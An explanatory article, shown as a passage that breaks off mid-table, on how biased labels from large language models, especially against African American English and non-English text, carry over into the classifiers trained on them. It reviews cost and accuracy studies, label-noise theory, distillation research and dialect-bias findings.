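# Inherited Annotator Bias in Training Labels Generated by Large Language Models

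## What happens when a language model labels the data that trains another model?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam or not spam, or hateful or harmless. Most classifiers learn from examples: someone collects texts and labels each one, then runs a training program that adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels. For a long time, people did the labelling. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* describes the usual routine, in which annotators label a subsample of the data and that subsample is used to train an algorithm that labels the rest. Since the early 2020s, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) in place of the annotators. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous quantities of text and can follow written instructions.

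Labeling data with an LLM saves a great deal of money, but one model's tendencies can end up in every classifier trained on its labels. If the LLM regularly labels a harmless dialect word as an insult, a classifier trained on its output may learn to make the same mistake. Claims about this problem often conflate three findings that each need separate evidence: that an LLM labels badly, that its labels are biased, and that a classifier trained on them inherits the bias.

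### From 10,000 posts to several million

Suppose a research group wants to know how much hate speech appears on a social network and has five million posts to search. It draws 10,000 of them, all unlabelled, at random. The group writes an instruction that defines hate speech and asks for one of two answers, "hateful" or "harmless". A script sends the instruction to an LLM with each post and stores the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot labelling if the instruction contains no worked examples, and few-shot labelling if it contains a handful. An LLM used this way is called an LLM annotator, and each stored answer is a synthetic label, meaning a label assigned by a model instead of a person.

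The group then takes a small language model that has already learned general patterns of text. A common choice is BERT, a Google model whose basic version has roughly 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. For each of the 10,000 posts, BERT outputs a probability that the post is hateful. The training program compares that probability with the synthetic label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, usually going through the whole set several times. The resulting student classifier never receives the group's definition of hate speech and learns the category only from which posts carried which label.

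Finally, the group runs the student classifier on all five million posts. The group may publish the totals, or a platform may use the classifier to decide which posts to hide. Other developers use such classifiers to pick web pages for training the next language model. In each case, hardly anyone reads the individual decisions.

The LLM could label all five million posts itself, but that would cost much more. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) calculated the cost of labeling an existing social science dataset of 6.2 million tweets. At the prices of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 would have cost about $8,990 for the full set and $15 for 1,000 tweets. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, would have charged about $124 for the same 1,000, and trained research assistants about $187.

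In this example, people wrote the posts and the LLM generated only the labels. In a related practice, the LLM also writes the text. A researcher prompts it for a negative film review, for instance, and uses "negative" as the label. Golde and colleagues, whose work Pangakis and Wolken review, used ChatGPT this way to produce positive and negative texts for a classifier. This adds a further problem, because the LLM also determines which topics and dialects appear. In real text, the dialects are already present and the error is in the label, which a person can check by reading the same post.

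### Gold labels, false positives and kappa

A gold label is the human label that a study treats as correct and checks other labels against. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, the gold label under majority voting is "hateful" and the third annotator's label is discarded. Despite the name, gold labels contain mistakes, and in hate-speech data they can also carry dialect bias.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts, the gold labels mark 100 as hateful and 900 as harmless. An LLM flags 160 posts, of which 80 are hateful and 80 are harmless.

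| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts labelled correctly | (80 + 820) / 1,000 | 90% |
| Recall | Share of hateful posts found | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 80 / 160 | 50% |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall | 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) | 0.62 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless posts wrongly flagged | 80 / 900 | 8.9% |

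Despite the 90% accuracy, half of the flagged posts are harmless. For anyone worried about wrongful removal, the false positive rate matters most, and it can reach 100%. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, asked GPT-3.5 to estimate how human annotators would judge Arabic posts for sexism. When they wrote the instruction in Arabic too and reduced each estimate to a single label, every post in the test set came out as sexist.

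Kappa measures agreement between two annotators after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 100 posts, each marks 10 as hateful, and they give the same label to 90 posts. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on "hateful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. So 90% raw agreement can mean only moderate agreement beyond chance when one category is rare, as hate speech usually is.

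### Why the practice spread

Much of the early enthusiasm goes back to *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), a short paper that compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, using identical written instructions. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation, what its topic was and which side it took on a US internet law. Zero-shot, ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, around one thirtieth of the crowd price.

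The result holds up as a comparison with crowd workers, but the way accuracy was measured limits it. Gilardi and colleagues took their gold labels from political science students and computed accuracy only on texts where both student annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the harder cases. They also found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other 91% to 97% of the time, depending on a randomness setting, compared with 79% agreement for the trained students and 56% for crowd workers. These much-repeated figures are raw percentages, not kappa, and a model that made the same mistake on every run would score 100%. Even on the simple question of whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the datasets.

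Gilardi and colleagues tested the labels themselves, and Pangakis and Wolken then tested classifiers trained on such labels. They took 14 classification tasks from recent social science articles and chose datasets in password-protected archives, so the answers were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. For each task, they checked GPT-4 against 250 human-labelled texts and revised the instruction where GPT-4 had made mistakes. GPT-4 then labelled 1,000 more texts. They trained BERT and similar small models on those labels, trained the same models on human labels, and scored all the models on another 1,000 human-labelled texts.

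The median gap in F1 between students trained on human labels and those trained on GPT-4 labels was 0.039. BERT reached a median of 0.62 with 1,000 human labels and 0.59 with 1,000 GPT-4 labels. With only 250 human labels it scored 0.34, which largely explains why GPT-4 labels appeal to projects with small budgets. The gap was larger for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with medians of 0.55 for human labels and 0.42 for GPT-4 labels. Even with GPT-4 labels, people still had to label the texts used to revise the instruction, tune the students and test the results.

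Models with similar F1 scores also made different errors. BERT trained on human labels had a median precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.54. Trained on GPT-4 labels, it had a precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.74, so it flagged too much, much as GPT-4 did with 0.51 and 0.80. When revising the instructions, Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4's most common mistake was to react to loosely associated language. In a task about American political speeches, for example, it marked any mention of a foreign country as a reference to immigration.

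All 14 tasks were in English, which was normal for the field. Of the twelve studies of LLM annotation that Pavlovic and Poesio reviewed, nine used only English data, two used mostly English, and one added French and Dutch. Gilardi and colleagues listed performance across languages as a question for later work. The evidence that persuaded many researchers to adopt LLM annotators is therefore of little use for judging how well LLMs label text in Tamil, Swahili or Basque.

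### What makes a model English-centric

An English-centric model is one whose training text, instructions and human feedback are mostly in English. The imbalance starts with the supply of text. In *Lost in Translation*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) say there is several orders of magnitude more digital text in English than in any other language. They trace this to British colonialism, American influence, and the early internet platforms and standards that US companies built in English first. Most of the English text is in Standard English, so speakers of other English dialects can be at a disadvantage too.

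Few developers disclose their language mix. ChatGPT is a closed product, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) notes that even companies that release a model for download often reveal little about its training data beyond the total amount. The mixes that are published vary widely. The chip maker NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on 25 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Multilingual data in nineteen languages makes up about 5% of the mix, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which reused its design. NVIDIA also added English text by machine-translating web pages from nine languages, including Chinese and Russian. Its much larger follow-up, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has multilingual data in eleven languages. Droste and colleagues raised the share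 of German in their own model, but it still made up 7.2% of the first and longest training phase, compared with 50.3% for English web text.

Apertus, a Swiss model built for wide language coverage, is at the other end. Its developers trained version 1 on 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English (the Swiss AI Initiative has since released version 1.5). Those 1,810 languages average about 0.02% of the data each, and their shares are very uneven. The training mixture in *TokEval* (2026), which imitates the imbalance of real datasets, has 266 times as much Russian as Tamil.

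The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, can widen the gap. It learns which fragments to keep whole from a sample of text. If the sample is English, it keeps common English words as single tokens but splits other scripts into small pieces. The word "Tamil" in Tamil script has five characters, which computers store as fifteen bytes, and a tokenizer trained without Tamil may need a token for every byte. When training uses a fixed number of tokens, the model trains on less of the text in a language that needs more tokens per sentence. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), an English-only tokenizer reduced Tamil's share of the text actually used to 41% below its share of the text selected for training. Balanced tokenizers also changed the shares, raising Chinese by up to 38% and lowering Hungarian by up to 23%.

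After this first stage, developers train the model on sample instructions with good answers, and often on feedback in which people compare two answers and choose the better one. Both strongly shape how an LLM annotator interprets a request such as "mark the offensive posts" and what it counts as offensive. English dominates at this stage even in projects that set out to avoid it. The developers of EuroLLM, a European model for 35 languages, cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the mix after the first phase of pretraining, according to *EuroLLM-9B* (2025). But in the instruction data for the later and larger version, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), English makes up 60%, all other languages together 20%, and code, mathematics and science the rest. NVIDIA produced much of the multilingual instruction data for Nemotron 3 Nano by machine-translating English examples into five languages. The translated examples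 keep the situations and assumptions of the originals. Figures on the languages used in human feedback are harder to find than those for training text, so this part of the explanation relies more on reasoning than on published data.

### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "bias" for several faults that call for different tests.

The simplest problem is lower accuracy in one language. An LLM might label 90% of English posts correctly but only 75% of Tamil posts. Tamil speakers then get worse service, even if the extra mistakes fall on hateful and harmless posts alike. A researcher needs gold labels of similar quality in both languages to detect the gap.

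An LLM can be equally accurate on two dialects and still treat their speakers unequally. This happens if it flags harmless posts in African-American English (AAE) more often than posts with the same meaning in Standard American English (SAE). For example, "he be working" in AAE means that he works regularly, which an SAE speaker might express as "he is usually working". Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 posts in each dialect. Each set contains 900 harmless posts, and the LLM makes 60 errors on each set. In SAE, it wrongly flags 30 harmless posts and misses 30 hateful ones. In AAE, all 60 errors are harmless posts wrongly flagged. Accuracy is 94% for both dialects, but the false positive rate is 3.3% for SAE and 6.7% for AAE.

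Bias is hardest to measure when a model applies one culture's norms to another's speech. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a multilingual model that links "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult. Such a model could label an insult as harmless even if it read each word correctly. An annotator who shares the English association would make the same mistake, so whether a study detects the error depends on whose labels it treats as gold.

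These faults are all in the LLM's labels. Pangakis and Wolken warned that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would magnify GPT-4's biases instead of offsetting them, but they did not test this by comparing dialects or groups of speakers.

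## Why does a classifier reproduce its labeller's errors instead of averaging them out?

A student classifier learns an LLM's labelling mistakes along with the task if they follow a feature of the text that the student can detect, such as a dialect word. Scattered mistakes cancel out because correct labels on similar texts outnumber them, so the student learns the right answer.

### The same number of errors, two different classifiers

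Suppose 1,000 of the research group's 10,000 labelled posts are in a dialect and 900 of those are harmless. The LLM wrongly flags a quarter of the harmless dialect posts (225) as hateful and labels every other post correctly.

If the 225 flags fell at random, no word or phrase would separate the flagged posts from the other 675. The student could at best match the overall rate and give each harmless dialect post a 25% probability of being hateful. A classifier normally outputs the likelier label, which would always be "harmless" here, so the student would flag none of the 900 posts and its decisions would be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

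Now suppose the LLM labels every post containing "finna", an African American English word for "about to", as hateful, and the word appears in 225 of the harmless posts. Every training post with "finna" is then labelled "hateful", so the classifier learns to label new posts containing the word the same way.

| | Flags scattered at random | Flags on every post with "finna" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training data | 225 | 225 |
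| Harmless dialect posts the student flags | 0 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| False positive rate for the dialect | 0% | 25% |
| Student's accuracy against gold labels | 100% | 97.75% |
| Student's agreement with the LLM | 97.75% | 100% |

Dialect posts make up a tenth of the data, so a 25% false positive rate for their writers lowers overall accuracy by just 2.25 points. Checking the student against the LLM's own labels would mislead the group, because the biased student would get a perfect score and rank above the unbiased one.

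Scattered errors can still do harm if they are more common in one dialect. The student that flags no harmless posts still gives those in the dialect a 25% probability of being hateful, compared with roughly zero for the others. If a platform lowers its removal threshold from 50% to 20% to catch more hate speech, it will remove all 900 harmless dialect posts.

Random errors also form accidental patterns in small datasets. If a word occurs in only four harmless dialect posts, there is about a 5% chance that the LLM flagged at least three of them. If it did, the student may treat the word as a sign of hate. For a word that occurs in 40 such posts, the chance that the LLM flagged more than half is below one in a thousand. More labels therefore help against random error but not with "finna", where ten times as many posts would give the student ten times as much evidence for the wrong rule.

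### LLM errors follow patterns

Researchers call wrong labels in training data "label noise", and much of their theory assumes the kind that cancels out. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most methods that adjust the training objective to withstand wrong labels assume the errors are unrelated to each example's content. It also describes a statistical test that rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset.

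Human errors have patterns too. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that image classifiers memorised real annotators' mistakes more easily than the same proportion of artificial random ones, probably because people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) defines memorisation as reproducing the proportions of the labels in the training data. If three nearly identical posts carry two "hateful" labels and one "harmless" label, a network that has memorised them outputs "hateful" two thirds of the time, whatever the correct answer is.

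*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) made a similar comparison for LLM labels, using Meta's Llama-3-70B to label the relationships between words in sentences zero-shot. The labels had about the same overall error rate as a randomly corrupted set, but their accuracy varied much more from class to class. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that, in datasets of linked items, LLM errors concentrate on a few plausible wrong classes and are harder to handle than uniform noise. Neither paper looked at dialects, but errors like these form a pattern that a student model can learn.

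### Splitting the error in two

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) express the argument as a formula with three distributions of labels for a given text. P is the true distribution, so if 10% of competent annotators would call a post hateful, P gives "hateful" a probability of 0.1. P_S is the LLM's distribution, and P̂ ("P-hat") is the student classifier's.

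The distance between two distributions is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over the labels y

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows when Q, the LLM's distribution, gives a low probability to labels that are common under P. If P gives "hateful" 10% and Q gives it 20%, the divergence is 0.04 (using natural logarithms). If Q gives it 90%, the divergence is 1.76.

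Adapting a 1998 result by Tom Heskes, Lu and Smith then write:

expected KL(P ‖ P̂) ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + expected KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

The left side is the student's expected error, averaged over the training sets that the LLM might have produced. KL(P ‖ P_S) is the approximation error, the distance between the truth and the LLM's labelling habits. It doesn't depend on the student or the number of labels, so labelling more posts doesn't reduce it. Expected KL(P_S ‖ P̂) is the estimation error, which measures how far the student is from those habits after training on a limited sample. More synthetic labels shrink it, at least until the student reaches the limit of what a model of its size can represent. With enough labels, the student closely reproduces the LLM's labelling, including its errors.

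The formula is only approximate, because KL divergences do not generally add up. In an exact version, the estimation part would weight each label by its true probability P, whereas Lu and Smith weight it by P_S. The difference matters when the student is closer to the truth than the LLM is. Suppose the true probability of "hateful" is 10%, the LLM's is 30% and the student's is 20%. The student's divergence from the truth is 0.04, but the formula gives 0.14 because it counts any disagreement with the LLM as additional error. It therefore cannot represent a student that outperforms its labeller, which does happen.

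The formula also measures error in probabilities, while most users care about decisions. In the example with scattered flags, the LLM gives every harmless dialect post a 25% probability of being flagged instead of 0%, so the approximation error is above zero, yet the student decides every case correctly. Conversely, moving a probability from 49% to 51% changes the divergence by less than 0.001 but reverses the decision. Because the formula averages over all texts, it does not show whether the error is spread evenly or is concentrated in one dialect.

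### Four datasets and two small labellers

Lu and Smith tested the practice on four English datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, which the models had to label positive or negative. Ecommerce contains product listings in four categories. Manifestos contains passages from party manifestos, which the models had to label as being about the past, present or future. Toxic contains tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and most are in the "offensive" class.

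The labellers were the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each prompt contained three worked examples. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts per dataset, using either gold labels or one LLM's labels, with five runs for each set of labels. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The last column is the share of test texts that received the same label in all five runs.

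| Dataset | Source of labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Gold | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| | Qwen 3B | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| | Qwen 7B | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Ecommerce | Gold | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| | Qwen 3B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| | Qwen 7B | 92.7 | 92.9 | 69.4 |
| Manifestos | Gold | 83.6 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| | Qwen 3B | 66.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| | Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
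| Toxic | Gold | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| | Qwen 3B | 86.9 | 65.2 | 47.4 |
| | Qwen 7B | 83.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 |

Synthetic labels barely reduced performance on film reviews. On the harder tasks the losses were large and fell mainly on the rarer classes. With 7B labels, accuracy on Toxic dropped by 7 points but macro-F1 dropped by 19. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that the LLM and the RoBERTa student both did consistently worse on minority classes. This is consistent with the student inheriting the LLM's errors, although they did not count how often the two made the same mistake on the same text. A larger labeller was not always better, since the 7B labels produced a worse hate-speech classifier than the 3B labels.

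The students trained on LLM labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith attribute this plateau to the approximation error. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A direct test would have been to train another student on labels with the same number of errors scattered at random.

The instability is harder to explain. For Manifestos, two students trained on the same 7B labels could easily disagree about a passage. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.44, compared with 0.84 for students trained on gold labels. Lu and Smith suggest that small fluctuations matter more where the LLM is far from the truth. Their formula does not imply this, because the estimation error does not depend on P, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. Moving from the 3B to the 7B labeller raised alpha on two datasets and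 lowered it on the other two.

### Replacing the doubtful labels

Lu and Smith tried two repairs on the 7B labels. Both replace labels that look unreliable with human ones.

Entropy filtering uses the probability the LLM gives each possible label. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels are equally likely. Lu and Smith ranked the texts by entropy and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% of labels. The consistency ensemble instead has the LLM label the same text several times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and replaces the label if the answer changes.

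| Accuracy | 7B labels alone | With entropy filtering | With consistency ensemble | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Ecommerce | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Manifestos | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Toxic | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Entropy filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, despite the added human labels. But it raised macro-F1 on Manifestos and Toxic by about 2 and 5 points respectively, so some of the corrections were probably in the rare classes. Predictions became more consistent across runs on every dataset except Toxic, where the share of texts given the same label in all runs fell from 77% to 56%.

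According to the paper's introduction, the repairs recover only 60% to 75% of the lost performance, and neither stabilises training. The consistency ensemble did better than that in the results, recovering 84% of the lost accuracy on Manifestos and more than 90% of the lost macro-F1 on both Manifestos and Toxic. On three datasets, its predictions were about as stable as with gold labels, or slightly more so. The main uncertainty is whether the ensemble costs less than labelling more texts by hand, because Lu and Smith do not report how many labels changed between prompts and so needed a human replacement.

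Neither method is well suited to the "finna" problem. If an LLM confidently flags the word under every prompt, its answers will be consistent and have low entropy, so its mistakes would pass both checks.

### Do stronger labellers solve the problem?

The Qwen models in this experiment were small even by 2025 standards, and Lu and Smith expected their warning to matter less as LLMs improved. Two studies from 2026 used much stronger labellers and reached rather different conclusions.

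In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to find names in English text and classify them, for example as people, places or chemicals. Student models trained on the LLM labels scored within about 3 F1 points of the LLM that labelled their data, and 9 to 17 points below students trained on clean labels. On OntoNotes, a standard dataset with 18 types of name, the LLM scored 66.2, its student 65.5 and a student trained on clean labels 82.0.

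Merdjanovska and colleagues also checked where the errors fell, which Lu and Smith had not done. About 79% of the names that the student missed were ones the LLM had also got wrong, and for names with partly wrong boundaries the figure was 81%. The overlap was smaller for invented names (63%) and wrong types (55%), so the student made many of those errors by itself. These percentages probably overstate copying somewhat, because some names are difficult for any model. The researchers give no equivalent figure for a student trained on clean labels.

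In a further experiment, removing every wrong LLM label from one dataset, using the gold labels to find them, brought the student close to the performance of one trained on clean data. The wrong labels had therefore caused most of the gap between the two. In practice there are no gold labels to identify the errors, so the paper's method ignores a label when the student's prediction differs from it and has low confidence. This raised F1 by an average of 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset. The method works only while the student's prediction still differs from the wrong label, and the student soon learns to reproduce systematic errors.

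The strongest evidence in favour of LLM labels comes from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from either crowd workers or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With 3,800 labels from each source, the classifiers performed similarly. Three of the four student models did better when trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The largest gain in macro-F1 was from 0.726 to 0.771. For the fourth model, adding more GPT-5.2 labels reduced macro-F1 from 0.736 to 0.718.

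Part of the LLM's success may come from how people labelled the data. Each human training label came from one crowd worker, while the gold labels in the test set were majority votes. Individual workers' quirks therefore counted as errors. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on 84% of test comments. An LLM can provide better training labels than a single annotator and still make systematic errors.

Such errors appeared in comments about border control, where GPT-5.2 assigned the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than the human annotators, and a large Qwen3.5 model did so 55 points more often. Border vocabulary often occurs with negative language, whatever the writer's opinion, and the LLMs seem to have reacted to the combination. Few enough comments were about this topic that the effect on overall scores was negligible, much like the 2.25 points in the worked example. Hakimi and colleagues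 measured this gap in the labels but did not report the student classifiers' results by topic.

The students trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They gave more than 90% probability to the wrong answer in 11% to 30% of their errors with GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5 labels, compared with 2% to 14% for students trained on human labels. Platforms often send only low-confidence decisions to human moderators, who would then see fewer of the mistakes. However, the LLM-label students trained on about 25,000 labels and the human-label students on 3,800, which may account for some of the extra confidence.

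### When a student softens, copies or amplifies an error

Training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher) is called knowledge distillation, and researchers studied it long before LLM annotators became common. The teacher usually supplies a probability for every label, and the student often trains on gold labels as well. Much of the evidence comes from image classification. This research helps explain what can happen to an LLM's errors, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

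A student can reduce its teacher's errors because training picks up strong patterns before weak ones. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) proved for a simple linear model that distillation reinforces this tendency. Suppose training recovers 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student trained for equally long on the teacher's output recovers 81% of the strong pattern (90% of 90%) but only 25% of the weak one (50% of 50%). Scattered errors tend to fade because they are weak patterns, which is one way a student can outperform its teacher, but an error tied to a common word is a strong pattern and survives. The correct treatment of a rare dialect could also fade if there are few examples of it. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that, in most of their language experiments, students were more confident than the teacher where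 the teacher was already confident.

In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved a limit on this kind of self-correction. They studied kernel regression, which predicts numbers by smoothing over similar examples, with a teacher whose bias did not shrink as its data grew. A student trained to match this teacher kept a constant amount of error, however large the sample. In their alternative, the teacher learns to predict the student's mistakes, and the student corrects them over several rounds. This removes the bias in their setting, but it requires some examples with true answers.

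Training a classifier to copy another model can make it unfair even as its overall accuracy improves. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a face classifier that performed about equally well across racial groups when trained independently. Its teacher was more accurate on average but worse on one group. After distillation, the student's overall accuracy rose, but that group gained less, so the student no longer performed equally well across groups.

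A student model can amplify the LLM's bias simply by choosing the likelier label. If "finna" in the worked example instead appeared in 375 harmless posts and the LLM flagged 60% of them, 225 labels would again be wrong. The student would learn that a post with the word is probably hateful and flag all 375, raising the false positive rate for the dialect from 25% in the labels to 42% in the student's decisions. If the LLM flagged 40% of them, the student would flag none. The same jump can happen earlier, during labelling, when a project stores only one label per text, as most LLM labelling projects do. An LLM that gives "hateful" a probability of 55% whenever a certain word appears will output "hateful" every time if it always picks the likelier label, and the labels used to train the student won't include that probability.

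*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found that distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes or groups. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points compared with training on the original labels, but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. On a dataset for predicting income, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, while accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. But on CIFAR-100, an easier image dataset, even the worst class improved until the researchers made some classes rare.

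Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to classes on which the teacher was often wrong but confident. The student generally adopted that confidence and was mostly less accurate than the teacher on those classes. The researchers then used gold labels to identify the classes the teacher handled badly and reduced its influence on them. This raised average accuracy on the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes from 45.4% to 48.6%, and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found a similar pattern in particle physics. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, but it pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes on examples where they would have done better without distillation.

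*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that when a teacher retained some bias after debiasing, its student might amplify it. Students generally matched their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged from them on unfamiliar kinds, so a test on familiar data could miss the problem.

Softer labels, which spread the teacher's probability more evenly across the possible answers, may help. Raising a setting called temperature softens the labels. At a temperature of 5, a split of 88% to 12% becomes 60% to 40%. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that higher temperatures made students fairer on three datasets, including the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, and that some students became fairer than their teachers. Projects that store only the LLM's final answer cannot use this method, because it requires the probabilities.

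Pangakis and Wolken predicted that a student would magnify GPT-4's biases, but other outcomes are possible. *TabAgent* (2026) describes a small classifier that took over decisions from an LLM agent, a system that carries out tasks by choosing software tools. The classifier reproduced the agent's skewed choices without enlarging them and behaved more consistently than the agent. *TabAgent* recommends removing unwanted bias from the agent's decisions before training, because correcting only the classifier would work against what it had learned to imitate.

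## How do dialect and identity biases pass from labels into trained classifiers?

Even before LLMs labelled their training data, hate-speech classifiers flagged harmless text in African-American English (AAE) too often. Human annotators had marked AAE tweets as offensive, and the classifiers learned the association. LLM annotators also judge a text more harshly in AAE than in Standard American English, and classifiers trained on their labels over-flag AAE. A direct comparison is needed to tell whether LLM labels make the problem worse than human labels did.

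### How human annotators passed on the bias

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Alphabet's toxicity detector, Perspective, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* to introduce their study of where such scores come from.

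Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One had about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used an existing program, built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race, that gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) or in "white-aligned" English.

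The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English (AAE), the more often annotators labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). The correlations with the more severe hate labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets.

| Training labels | Wrongly flagged as | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned |
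|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection had a false positive rate five times as high for AAE as for white-aligned tweets. It was also more accurate on AAE, so anyone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE. Most tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that applied the label freely to AAE would usually match the annotators.

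The false positives also show that the classifier did more than copy annotators' individual mistakes. It flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, probably because AAE wording had predicted the offensive label so well in training.

The same classifier also showed this pattern in a collection of 56 million tweets, where it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. This smaller difference is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the dialect estimator. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that both comparisons assume the average tweet is equally offensive in each group.

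*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tested classifiers trained on five human-labelled datasets and found the same direction of bias in almost every case. In one exception, among tweets containing a form of the n-word that is common in AAE, a classifier labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech substantially more often than black-aligned ones. It had apparently learned something about how the word's meaning depends on the surrounding language.

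Biased human labels also distort tests of the classifier. Suppose AAE speakers would consider 100 of their tweets harmless, but annotators flag 20 of them. A classifier flags those 20 and 10 more. Measured against the annotators' labels, it wrongly flags 10 of 80 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Measured against the speakers' judgments, it wrongly flags 30 of 100, a rate of 30%. False positive rates can therefore understate the harm when a study's gold labels come from annotators who over-flag a dialect.

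### What happened when people knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether more information would change the human labels. They collected five annotations per tweet for 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, using different workers for each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third group was asked directly to consider the author's likely race. Researchers call these cues "priming". The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

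| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

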